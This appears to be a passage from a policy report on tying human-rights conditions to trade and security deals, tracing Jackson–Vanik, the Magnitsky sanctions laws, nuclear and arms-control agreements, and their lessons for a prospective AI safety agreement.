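By 2012 the Jackson–Vanik amendment was causing more trouble for American exporters than for Russia. It still covered Russia, although Russians had been free to emigrate for two decades and presidents had long certified their government as compliant. When Russia joined the World Trade Organization that August, the amendment conflicted with the organization's rules, as it later did in Kazakhstan's case, so American exporters could not count on the tariff cuts that Russia now owed other members. The Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations* (2010) describes a February 2010 conference at which Blake Marshall, a business consultant, predicted this problem.

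Exporters wanted Congress to repeal the Jackson–Vanik amendment for Russia, but some of its old defenders did not want to give it up without getting something in return. Richard Perle, who had helped to draft it as Henry Jackson's aide, told a conference that repeal would remove "iconic legislation" while Russia's human-rights record was still poor. Mark Talisman, once Charles Vanik's chief of staff, doubted that Congress could ever pass such a law again. Sarah Mendelson, a human-rights specialist at a Washington think tank, replied that the amendment no longer gave anyone leverage over abuses in Russia. She suggested targeted sanctions as one alternative.

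### From a country's trade to a person's bank account

Sergei Magnitsky was a Russian tax lawyer and auditor who documented fraud by people connected with the government. The authorities arrested him in November 2008, and he died in prison a year later after being tortured, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Rights and Anti-Corruption Sanctions* (2026). William Browder, the investor whose fund Magnitsky had worked for, then lobbied Congress to punish the officials involved. Senator Ben Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, wrote a bill to sanction them. The Obama administration resisted it, partly because it wanted Moscow's cooperation on other matters.

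The trade problem gave Cardin and his allies leverage. They said they would not vote for repeal without the sanctions, and Congress put both into one act. The House passed it by a vote usually given as 365 to 43 and the Senate by 92 to 4, and Obama signed it on 14 December 2012. This was linkage, but the bargain was made entirely among parties in Washington. Supporters of human rights got the sanctions, exporters got the repeal, and the Russian government got permanent normal trade relations without having to promise anything.

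The 2012 act requires the president to identify and sanction people responsible for Magnitsky's detention, abuse or death, or for the cover-up. It also covers people responsible for abuses against other Russians who expose official wrongdoing or defend human rights. The low US tariffs on Russian goods did not depend on how Russia responded to the act, and they remained in place until Congress suspended them in April 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

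Sanctions on named officials are a credible threat because they are so small. Freezing a prison official's bank account does Americans almost no harm, so the United States can keep it frozen for decades. But the Russian state also loses almost nothing, and an official with no money abroad and no wish to visit the United States may not lose much either.

### How a listing works

Suppose guards in Norland, the fictional country from the opening section, torture a lawyer who documented police corruption. A local human-rights group wants the United States to sanction the prison's governor under the Global Magnitsky Act of 2016, which extended the approach of the earlier law on Russia to the whole world.

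The group would collect evidence, such as witness statements, medical records and proof that the governor was in command, and send it to the State Department or the Treasury. The act requires the president to consider credible information from human-rights organisations and foreign governments, as well as joint submissions from the chair and senior opposition member of certain congressional committees. Some human-rights groups claim that a large share of past listings relied partly on recommendations like the group's.

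The governor's conduct must then meet the legal test. The statute covers gross violations against people who expose official wrongdoing or defend human rights, so the lawyer's case qualifies, while the torture of an ordinary burglar might not. A 2017 executive order, which the government uses to apply the act, covers "serious human rights abuse" against anyone and does not define the phrase.

The treasury secretary decides whom to sanction after consulting the secretary of state and the attorney general. No court has to convict the official first. Committee leaders can ask the president for a decision on a particular person, and the act gives him 120 days to answer. However, when Obama signed the act, he reserved the right not to answer. In October 2018 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for a decision on who was responsible for the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.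 The first Trump administration later sanctioned some Saudi officials but reportedly refused to give the committee its decision. The Biden administration received several such requests and reportedly answered one in writing.

Once the Treasury lists the governor, American banks must freeze any property he has within US jurisdiction, Americans may not do business with him, and he cannot enter the country. Foreign banks often close a listed person's accounts too, to avoid trouble with American regulators. For an official with money in London or Dubai, losing those accounts may be worse than the American freeze.

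The governor can ask the Treasury to remove him from the sanctions list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act* (2020), grounds for removal include showing that he did not engage in the conduct he was sanctioned for, being prosecuted for it, or changing his behaviour and facing consequences. The president can also remove him for reasons of US national security. The executive must justify a removal to congressional committees in advance, but Congress does not vote on it. Norland's government has no formal role in removals, although it could help the governor by prosecuting him.

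### Russia's reply

Two weeks after Obama signed the 2012 act, Vladimir Putin signed a law that banned Americans from adopting Russian children. The law is named after Dima Yakovlev, a toddler who died in Virginia in 2008 when his adoptive father left him in a hot car. Americans had adopted about 60,000 Russian children since the Soviet collapse, including nearly a thousand in 2011. The ban also stopped adoptions already under way, some by families who had met the child. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the ban unlawfully discriminated against the American applicants.

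The same law restricted Russian civic groups that took American money, and it created a Russian blacklist. When the United States published its first 18 names in April 2013, Russia barred 18 Americans the next day, among them former commanders of the Guantánamo prison. In July a Moscow court convicted Magnitsky of tax evasion, more than three years after his death. Another court had already acquitted a prison doctor, the only official to stand trial over the death.

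The act failed to get justice for Magnitsky inside Russia, but the Russian government clearly minded it. A Russian lawyer was still arguing against it in June 2016, when she met members of Donald Trump's campaign at Trump Tower. The dispute did not end all cooperation. The United States and Russia kept inspecting each other's nuclear forces under New START, their arms-control treaty, for years after the act passed.

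### The global act and its foreign counterparts

Congress passed the Global Magnitsky Act in December 2016 with a six-year limit, then made it permanent in April 2022 in the same law that suspended Russia's normal trade relations. Several allies adopted similar laws, all of which leave ministers or governments to choose whom to sanction. The European Union's version requires every member government to agree, so any one of them can block a listing.

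| Place | Year | Who decides | Listed | Where from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (global act) | 2016 | Treasury secretary, after consultation | 257 people and 326 organisations (July 2026) | More than 50 countries |
| Canada | 2017 | Cabinet | 70 people (end of 2018) | Russia, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Myanmar |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | Foreign secretary | 49 people and organisations (first round, July 2020) | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Myanmar, North Korea |
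| European Union | 2020 | All member governments | More than 100 people and organisations (2024) | Russia, China, North Korea and others |
| Australia | 2021 | Foreign minister | 39 people (first round, March 2022) | Russia |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The American total includes people listed for corruption, and many of the organisations are companies that a listed person owns. The State Department's *Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act Annual Report* (2026) gives a higher American total, 744, presumably because the department counts differently. Canada, Britain and the EU also sanction many abusers under separate programmes for single countries, such as Belarus and Iran.

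The EU's law is temporary. The current extension lasts until 8 December 2026, according to a resolution of the European Parliament (2026).

### Effects on other negotiations

Sanctions on individuals can disrupt other agreements if the target country retaliates, even though they are meant to leave the rest of the relationship alone. In March 2021 the EU sanctioned four Chinese officials and a security organisation over the repression in Xinjiang, alongside the United States, Britain and Canada. China responded the same day with sanctions on ten Europeans, including five members of the European Parliament. An investment agreement that the EU and China had concluded in principle three months earlier still needed the Parliament's consent. In May the Parliament voted 599 to 30 to stop considering the agreement until China lifted the sanctions. China lifted them for the parliamentarians in 2025,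 but by then the agreement had lost most of its support in Europe.

A sanctioned official may also be someone the sanctioning government needs to meet. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Li Shangfu, a Chinese general, for buying Russian weapons (this was under a different law and had nothing to do with human rights). Li became defence minister in March 2023. That June China refused to let him hold formal talks with the American defence secretary in Singapore, citing the sanctions. It probably had other reasons too, since relations were already bad. But Marco Rubio, whom China sanctioned in 2020 over his work on human rights, met China's foreign minister in July 2025, after becoming secretary of state that year. Governments seem able to work around such sanctions when they want to talk. Sanctions could still disrupt an AI incident channel run by soldiers or security officials, who are more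 likely than trade negotiators to be sanctioned.

### Whether listings change conduct

Good statistics on the effects of Magnitsky sanctions are scarce. Ferullo and Smith's *GloMag Sanctions Database* (2023) compiles the American listings from 2017 to 2022 so that researchers can study the connection between sanctions and human rights, but it does not measure the sanctions' effects. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group, examined UN targeted sanctions from the 1990s onwards and judged that about one in ten attempts to force a change of behaviour succeeded. Those sanctions included arms embargoes and were also used in civil wars, so the figure is only a rough guide to Magnitsky listings.

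The clearest success was the release of Andrew Brunson, an American pastor whom Turkey had held since 2016. In August 2018 the Treasury sanctioned Turkey's justice and interior ministers over his detention. A Turkish court released him in October, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on both ministers three weeks later. But Trump had also doubled tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium in August, when Turkey's currency was already collapsing, and the tariffs may well have mattered more than the sanctions. The case looks much like Romania's concessions in the 1980s, when the government also faced a narrow demand it could meet quickly and was rewarded soon after.

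Listings have been less effective when they implied a change in how a state governs. The United States listed Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, in December 2017, and about a year later activists reported a new round of detentions of gay men there. It listed Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party's chief in Xinjiang, in July 2020. He kept the job for another 17 months, and the repression did not end when he left.

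Sanctions may influence financial dealings more easily than repression. The US Treasury sanctioned Dan Gertler, an Israeli businessman, in 2017 over mining and oil deals in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2022 he agreed to return assets that Congo's government valued at about $2 billion, and Congo then supported his request for sanctions relief.

Defenders of these laws can say that they always had aims besides changing the listed person's conduct. By listing someone, the government keeps the proceeds of abuse out of American banks and shows victims that someone believes them. The threat of being listed might also deter officers who have not yet tortured anyone and want their children to study abroad. That deterrent effect could be large, but defenders could make the same argument if there were no effect, because nobody can observe abuses that did not happen.

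### Selective use

Critics have long complained that the United States spares officials of friendly governments. After Jamal Khashoggi's murder, it sanctioned other Saudis but not the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. American intelligence later concluded that he had approved the operation, and the Biden administration published that conclusion but did not sanction him.

The complaint grew in 2025. On 30 July the Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, for arbitrary detention and violating freedom of expression. Moraes was overseeing the trial of Jair Bolsonaro, a former president and Trump ally, for plotting a coup. Supporters of the sanctions said that Moraes had censored social media and jailed people without fair process. The court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and eleven days later the Treasury also sanctioned Moraes's wife and a company that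 held the family's property. Bolsonaro was in prison and Moraes was still a judge when the Treasury lifted the sanctions on all three on 12 December, two days after the lower house of Brazil's congress voted to shorten Bolsonaro's sentence.

The administration also removed people whom Biden had listed for corruption, including a former president of Paraguay and Antal Rogan, then a senior Hungarian official. Rubio said that keeping Rogan on the list was "inconsistent with U.S. foreign policy interests", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Rights and Anti-Corruption Sanctions* (2025). Some members of Congress objected that the administration had not sent the advance justification the act requires, but the removals stood.

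New listings have almost stopped. The Treasury sanctioned 70 people and organisations under the programme in 2024 and seven in 2025, and it removed four of those seven within the year. Human Rights First's *US Global Magnitsky Sanctions Report 2025* (2026) points out that the new administration made only six of the 2025 listings, since Rogan was listed in Biden's last weeks. Three of the six were Moraes, his wife and the company, and the other three were linked to an online scam compound in Burma. The State Department described the year's sanctions as serving "an America First foreign policy agenda".

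Some selectivity is unavoidable, because the Treasury has far too few staff to investigate every torturer. The 2025 cases are more damaging than this selectivity, because an official has less reason to change how he treats prisoners if he can expect to get off the list when Washington's alliances shift.

British courts do not offer much of a check either. REDRESS's *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues* reports that the UK Supreme Court upheld two Russia-related listings and deferred heavily to ministers' judgement.

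### A sanctions law that the president waived

The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026 shows how much a president can undo even when Congress writes "shall" into a law. Its Russia provisions concerned the war in Ukraine, not human rights, but a rights condition could include the same waiver.

The act required the president, within 30 days, to impose sanctions on Russian officials and banks, tariffs of up to 500% on Russian goods, and tariffs of up to 100% on certain countries that bought Russian oil or gas or helped Russia evade oil sanctions. The Senate passed it by 86 to 11 on 7 August, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The House passed it in September over the opposition of Democratic leaders (CBS News, *House passes Russia sanctions bill, overcoming opposition from Democratic leaders*, 2026), and Trump signed it on 18 September.

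The president could terminate the tariffs on Russian goods only after certifying that Russia had signed a peace agreement acceptable to Ukraine and stopped fighting, and Congress then had 30 days to object. To waive the tariffs, he only had to certify that a waiver was in the national interest and send a report explaining why. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) described both procedures before the House voted.

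FDD Action's *Myths vs. Facts on the Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing by an advocacy group that backed the bill, called it a myth that "the President will simply waive" the sanctions. It argued that the sanctions were mandatory and that each waiver required a signed certification. A day later, however, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) praised the bill for "allowing full Presidential discretion on waivers".

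Trump waived nearly all of it on 16 October, two days before the deadline. ABC News' *Trump puts new Russia sanctions passed by Congress on hold* (2026) reported that the White House did not immediately explain how this served the national interest. A week before the waiver, he had announced a deal to buy Russian diesel. *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (Singh and Ward, 2026) pointed to high oil prices and the coming midterm elections.

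The waiver has no end date, whereas Jackson–Vanik's waiver must be renewed every year. It also covers the section meant to lock in earlier Russia sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Waives New Russia Duties, Sanctions and Restrictions Under September Law* (2026), though those sanctions continue for now.

Members of both parties were furious. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that the waiver "defies clear congressional intent", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Trump's Russia waiver draws instant bipartisan backlash* (2026). Many members had not wanted such a waiver, as he said, but they had voted for a text that allowed it. Days earlier, Senator Darline Graham, who had taken her late brother's seat and helped pass the law, had said that it "gives the president tools that he can use if he so chooses".

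Congress probably could not have passed a stricter law without a fight. According to Steptoe, Trump offered his support on the condition that he keep flexibility over the sanctions. Eighty-six votes were more than enough to override a veto, but some of those senators would surely have withdrawn their support if the president had opposed the bill. They chose a law he would sign, and its waiver let him suspend it four weeks later.

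With the same waiver, a rights condition on an AI agreement would probably neither stop the deal nor free anyone. Removing the waiver later would require another law, which the president could veto. Congress had no quick way to respond to the Russia order, according to PBS News' *Trump's decision to waive Russian sanctions outrages Congress* (2026).

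## Security agreements with and without rights conditions

In October 1974 the Soviet government privately denied giving the emigration assurances that Henry Jackson had just published. Four weeks later Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed on limits to their nuclear forces. Both governments wanted those limits for their own safety, so the accord is a closer precedent for an AI safety agreement than a tariff or a textile protocol is.

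Congress has never made a major arms-control agreement with Moscow legally conditional on human rights, but it did write human-rights conditions into the rules for nuclear trade with China and for easing sanctions on North Korea.

| Agreement | Did a law tie it to rights? | What happened | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok accord on nuclear forces, 1974 | No | Reached during the emigration dispute; became the basis of SALT II | Both sides wanted limits |
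| SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, 1979 | No | Signed but never ratified | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, on top of military objections in the Senate |
| INF Treaty, banning medium-range missiles, 1987 | No | Ratified and carried out; ended in 2019 | Gorbachev gave up a link to missile defence; the US later left over a Russian missile |
| New START, limiting deployed warheads, 2010 | No | In force 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it over Ukraine, and it then expired |
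| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No; rights sanctions stayed in force separately | Took effect; the US withdrew in 2018 | A new president rejected its terms |
| Nuclear trade with China | Yes, from 1990 | Suspended until 1998 | China's nuclear exports |
| Sanctions relief for North Korea | Yes, from 2016 | Talks failed in 2019 | Disagreement over how much disarmament would earn how much relief |
| Saudi civil nuclear agreement, 2026 | No | Expected to take effect in December 2026 | Opponents, mostly worried about proliferation, lacked the votes to block it |

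The table is far from a controlled experiment. The agreements without a legal tie to human rights mostly limited weapons, whereas the two with one offered the other government something it wanted, reactors or an end to sanctions. Congress also imposed its conditions on governments that it already distrusted and that would have been hard to deal with anyway. The table also omits agreements that presidents never attempted because of a condition, so if conditions do most of their damage by discouraging presidents from trying, these eight cases can't show it. They are more useful for testing specific claims, such as the claim that Jimmy Carter's human-rights campaign sank SALT II.

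### Arms control with Moscow

The Vladivostok accord allowed each side 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry several independently aimed warheads. The emigration dispute got worse soon afterwards, and in January 1975 Moscow refused the American trade terms, but the arms talks continued. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* documents them from that February into the autumn. The Soviet leaders could evidently reject one deal over human rights while pursuing another that they wanted more.

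The dispute may still have done indirect harm. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the same volume treats the trade fight as a sign that détente had become an issue in American politics, one that later affected the 1976 presidential campaign. Ford faced a primary challenge from Ronald Reagan, who attacked détente, and left office without turning the accord into a treaty. But the two governments' disagreement about a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles was a more immediate obstacle.

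Carter inherited the talks and pressed human rights more publicly than Ford had. In February 1977 he wrote to the dissident Andrei Sakharov, and Brezhnev sent Carter an angry complaint. The next month Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, went to Moscow to propose cuts well below the Vladivostok ceilings, and the Soviet leaders rejected them within days. They objected that Washington was reopening terms already agreed, which would have been reason enough to refuse even without the letter to Sakharov. But Carter said that June that the Soviet reaction to his human-rights policy had been a bigger obstacle to the arms talks than he expected, so the policy probably delayed the talks somewhat.

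Disputes over human rights did not prevent an arms control treaty. In July 1978, while a Soviet court was trying the Jewish activist Anatoly Shcharansky, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went ahead with a meeting on arms control despite calls to cancel it. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, the year Jewish emigration reached its Brezhnev-era peak. Senators then objected to the treaty, mostly over verification and the size of Soviet missiles. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which it never held. Both sides still roughly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986.

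Jackson opposed SALT II too, but on military grounds. This weakens the argument that a rights concession can win votes for ratification. At least some of the senators who cared most about Soviet emigration thought the treaty was bad for American security, and more exit visas would probably not have changed their minds.

Reagan's 1987 treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, is the best example of a parallel track. American officials raised the cases of prisoners and refuseniks at the same summits where they discussed missiles, without making progress on one a condition for progress on the other. Mikhail Gorbachev, however, had delayed the treaty by refusing a deal on these missiles unless Reagan also limited his missile-defence programme.

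Gorbachev released Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986. Two months later, Sakharov publicly urged him to drop that link. Gorbachev did so within weeks, though he had many other reasons to want a deal. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5 in May 1988. A few days later, Reagan met dissidents and refuseniks at the American ambassador's house in Moscow, and then exchanged ratification papers with Gorbachev in the Kremlin.

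The parallel track shouldn't get too much credit here, because Gorbachev was already loosening controls at home and the Americans were asking him to go further in a direction he had chosen. Brezhnev is a harder test. He wasn't liberalising, yet he signed an arms treaty with a president who was criticising him over human rights.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The US Senate approved it by 71 to 26 in December 2010 and attached conditions on matters such as missile defence and the upkeep of American weapons. Inspections under the treaty continued through the dispute over the Magnitsky Act. The two governments completed a five-year extension in February 2021, a day after a Moscow court sent the opposition leader Alexei Navalny to prison.

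Inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine damaged arms control far more than any dispute over prisoners did.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 covered both security and human rights, so it fits neither category in the table. The Soviet Union had wanted a European conference for years, mainly to get recognition of the borders it had imposed after 1945. Western European governments insisted that the text also cover family reunification, travel and the circulation of information. This was linkage within the negotiations, since Moscow had to accept those provisions to get the ones on borders.

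The 35 signatories of the Helsinki Final Act promised to treat one another's frontiers as "inviolable", to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and to announce large military manoeuvres in advance. The text was non-binding, and nobody could enforce it. It also had no clause suspending some promises if a government broke others, so the arrest of a dissident in Moscow did not release any government from its promise to announce manoeuvres.

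Soviet leaders probably thought the Helsinki Final Act gave them recognition of Europe's borders in exchange for human-rights promises they would not have to keep. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report on whether their government was keeping those promises, and similar groups soon appeared elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. Congress set up its own commission to monitor compliance the same year. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and had crushed the Moscow group by 1982, so for its first decade the Final Act gave dissidents a standard to cite but little protection. Many historians nevertheless think it helped to weaken the communist governments by the late 1980s, though its effect is hard to separate from everything else that was weakening them.

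The Helsinki Final Act is the most hopeful precedent for including rights language in a security agreement. Moscow accepted the rights promises because it badly wanted the security provisions, and because the promises were broad and carried no penalty. The same features make the agreement a poor precedent for a condition that Congress could enforce.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Barack Obama's administration deliberately kept the 2015 nuclear deal narrow. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspection. In return, the United States and other governments lifted the sanctions they had imposed over the nuclear programme. American sanctions over human rights, terrorism and missiles remained, as Congress said they should in that year's law on reviewing the deal.

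John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, proposed an amendment to the review law requiring the president to certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans. The Senate rejected it by 54 to 45, although Republicans held the majority. Bob Corker, the Republican who had written the law, opposed such additions because they would have lost him Democratic support and probably drawn a veto. The amendment concerned terrorism, but a human-rights amendment would have faced the same objection.

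Keeping the subjects separate had drawbacks for both sides. Foreign banks stayed wary of Iran because of the remaining sanctions, and Iran complained that it was getting less relief than it had bargained for. Iran freed several imprisoned Americans, including the journalist Jason Rezaian, on the day the deal took effect in January 2016. American officials said they had negotiated this exchange separately, though it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence. Iranian political prisoners without American passports gained nothing comparable.

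Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected that its nuclear limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. Iran was complying at the time and did not suspend the wider inspections until 2021, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours such agreements. By September 2026 the United States and Iran were at war, and the Senate had just voted against halting the war, according to Arab News' *US Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war* (2026).

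Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. A broader deal might have had firmer support, but the opponents mostly wanted stricter terms on enrichment and missiles. There is little sign that a promise about prisoners would have saved the deal.

### Nuclear trade with China after Tiananmen

American companies can sell reactors to another country only if the two governments have a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Reagan sent Congress one with China in July 1985. Congress approved it that December but barred exports until the president had made several certifications, including one about whether China was helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. No president had made these certifications before the Tiananmen killings in June 1989.

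In February 1990 Congress suspended nuclear cooperation with China and added new terms for resuming it. The State Department's 1998 fact sheet, *Prerequisites for U.S.-PRC Nuclear Cooperation Pact*, lists them. The president had to certify that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping any country without nuclear weapons to get them. He also had to make the certifications left over from 1985, and to report either that China had made progress on political reform or that resuming nuclear trade was in the American national interest.

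The reform option covered lifting martial law, freeing political prisoners, ending reprisals for peaceful speech, showing greater respect for a free press and ending the jamming of American broadcasts, with Tibet expressly included. But the word "or" made these reforms an alternative, so China did not have to carry out any of them.

When Bill Clinton's officials tried to activate the nuclear agreement with China in 1997, they bargained over nuclear exports. China issued new export controls that September. Around the time of an October summit, it gave a written assurance about its nuclear dealings with Iran on the condition that Washington keep the text secret. American officials thought China would not have named Iran in a public document, according to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*. Romania had likewise preferred to end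 its exit tax quietly in 1983.

On 12 January 1998, Clinton made the nonproliferation certifications and chose the national-interest option instead of reporting progress on political reform (Clinton, 1998, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). Cooperation could begin in March, almost 13 years after Reagan had submitted the agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

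The nonproliferation terms explain the delay better than the rights condition does, although the rights condition was in place for eight of those years. The nonproliferation terms had already blocked exports for more than three years before Tiananmen. China did not satisfy Washington on them until late 1997, and the rights condition caused no delay after that.

The condition also has no clear successes. China freed Wei Jingsheng a second time and sent him to the United States in November 1997, less than three weeks after the summit. But the law had not specifically required his release, and Clinton could have lifted the suspension without it. Beijing may have been rewarding the general improvement in relations, which would be evidence for a parallel track.

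### North Korea's prison camps and the talks of 2018–2019

Congress made a much tighter link between security and human rights in the *North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act of 2016*. It passed the act almost unanimously after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, and set separate conditions for suspending the new sanctions and for ending them.

The terms are now in the U.S. Code. The president can suspend the sanctions for up to a year, but only after certifying that North Korea has made progress on six matters. Some concern crime and money, such as counterfeiting American currency. Others concern foreigners North Korea abducted, and one is "taking verified steps to improve living conditions in its political prison camps". The president can renew a suspension for 180 days at a time if North Korea keeps complying.

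To end the sanctions, the president must certify that North Korea has met all those terms and made "significant progress" on a second list. That list includes dismantling its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, "releasing all political prisoners", ending censorship of peaceful political activity, and "establishing an open, transparent, and representative society". The last requirement would have meant the end of Kim Jong Un's kind of rule. A UN inquiry estimated in 2014 that the camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. North Korea denies that the camps exist, but even the easier condition would have required it to let outsiders into them.

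Trump met Kim in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi the following February. Days before the second meeting, the Heritage Foundation (2019) warned that the United States could not lift its human-rights sanctions even if North Korea gave up its weapons. This was right about permanently ending the sanctions in the 2016 act, but the act lets the president waive many of them case by case, for up to a year at a time, by telling Congress that the waiver is important to national security. Trump could also revoke sanctions that rested only on executive orders, and support easing UN sanctions in the Security Council.

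American negotiators could therefore offer substantial temporary relief, but unless Congress changed the law, they could not promise to make it permanent in return for disarmament alone. North Korea had recent reason to worry about this, because the American side of the Iran deal had rested on waivers, and Trump had ended it in 2018 by refusing to renew them. North Korea would need years to rebuild a dismantled reactor, while the waivers it got in return would lapse unless renewed. Brezhnev had similarly complained in 1974 about getting low tariffs for only 18 months.

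The law did not require Trump to raise the camps, and he said after Singapore that he and Kim had discussed human rights only briefly. But in December 2018 the State Department issued a report on abuses that the law required, and the Treasury sanctioned three senior North Korean officials. North Korea's foreign ministry warned that such pressure could block the path to denuclearisation forever, though Kim still went to Hanoi two months later.

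The Hanoi summit failed over the nuclear bargain. Kim offered to dismantle the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the most damaging UN economic sanctions were lifted, but Trump wanted him to give up more. The Security Council had imposed those sanctions, so the terms of the 2016 act were not the immediate obstacle, though foreign companies would have hesitated to return while American sanctions remained.

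If the two leaders had settled the nuclear terms, Congress would eventually have had to either amend the act or leave the agreement dependent on yearly waivers. The talks never got that far. There is also no sign that the conditions improved life in the camps. A demand that only a new regime could meet gave the existing regime no reason to take the smaller steps.

### The Saudi nuclear agreement of 2026

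On 22 July 2026 Trump announced a civil nuclear cooperation agreement (a "123 agreement") with Saudi Arabia, whose government murdered Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 and imprisons its critics. According to the Arms Control Association, he sent it to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after a 90-day review unless Congress blocks it by joint resolution, and opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. In *Why US-Saudi nuclear deal could encounter hurdles in Congress* (2026), Al-Monitor expected questions about the kingdom's human-rights record and its nuclear ambitions.

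Human rights were prominent in an earlier bill on the same subject. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, introduced the *Saudi Nuclear Non-proliferation Act of 2019* a few months after Khashoggi's murder. The bill stated that the United States should not approve an agreement until Saudi Arabia had been truthful about his death and made significant progress on human rights, including by releasing political prisoners.

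That statement was a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force. The binding part of the bill required Congress to approve any agreement before it took effect, and required the president first to report on Khashoggi, political prisoners and several nuclear questions. If Congress approved, Saudi Arabia could have got its reactors without making any progress on human rights.

Markey reintroduced a version of the bill in March 2026 with six other senators. In *Senators Markey, Merkley Reintroduce Legislation to Restrict Saudi Access* (2026), Jeff Merkley's office presented it as the measure first introduced with Rubio. But the *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026* covers only uranium enrichment, spent-fuel reprocessing and inspections, and omits the earlier provisions on Khashoggi and the political prisoners.

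When Merkley and Markey introduced a resolution in October to block the signed agreement, every reason they gave concerned proliferation, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The agreement leaves open a path to enriching uranium in Saudi Arabia and does not require the Additional Protocol, which lets international inspectors visit more sites at shorter notice. On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote within days, but the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both houses, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The agreement should take effect later in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states. Democrats take control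 of both houses in January, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions.

Trump added a political condition of his own when he said the nuclear deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reported that this made the deal's future uncertain. The condition is not in the agreement's text, so Trump can drop it at any time.

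Rubio, by then secretary of state, defended the deal. He said Saudi Arabia could have turned to China or Russia if Washington had not signed, adding, "We're not the only show in town", according to ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The availability of other suppliers is a serious objection to any condition on reactor sales, whether about prisoners or inspections. It applies less to an agreement on reducing a shared danger, because no other country can make commitments on behalf of the United States.

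The Saudi debate suggests that members who dislike an authoritarian partner don't automatically demand human-rights terms from it. The critics may have expected arguments about proliferation to win more Republican votes, or they may have cared more about proliferation. Their interest in the rights terms had also faded in the seven years since the murder was news. China could be different, since members of both parties have kept passing laws about its treatment of Uyghurs and Hong Kong.

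Congress had not made even the safety terms binding. In a 2019 defence act, it had told presidents to require the Additional Protocol in new agreements or send a report explaining why not. Trump's administration sent the report in November 2025 and went ahead without the protocol, so this condition was as easy to avoid as the one Clinton avoided for China.

### Sakharov's argument about closed states

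In all these cases, human rights are treated as an optional addition to a safety agreement. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought the two were harder to separate. In August 1973 he told foreign reporters in Moscow that détente on the Soviet government's terms was dangerous. He said Western trade would relieve the government of problems it could not solve and let it concentrate on building up its strength. As a result, the West would face an armed state whose officials answered to nobody.

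The next month he urged Congress in an open letter to pass Jackson's amendment. Kissinger, whom Nixon had just nominated as secretary of state, disagreed. According to Time's *Soviet Union*, a report from that September, he said American policy aimed to relax tensions, not to transform Soviet society. Otherwise, he warned, "we will find ourselves massively involved in every country in the world".

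Sakharov's argument combines two worries. A closed state can cheat more easily, because no newspaper will report it and a scientist who reveals it will go to prison. It can also change course overnight, because nobody at home can object. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded after the Second World War, took up the second worry in October 1973. It argued that security required obstacles to a quick reversal of détente, and that letting dissenters reach their own public was basic to this. Sakharov kept to the broader idea for years. Yankelevich, who worked with him, quotes a 1980 statement in which Sakharov called the peaceful emergence of open, pluralistic societies the main condition for avoiding nuclear war.

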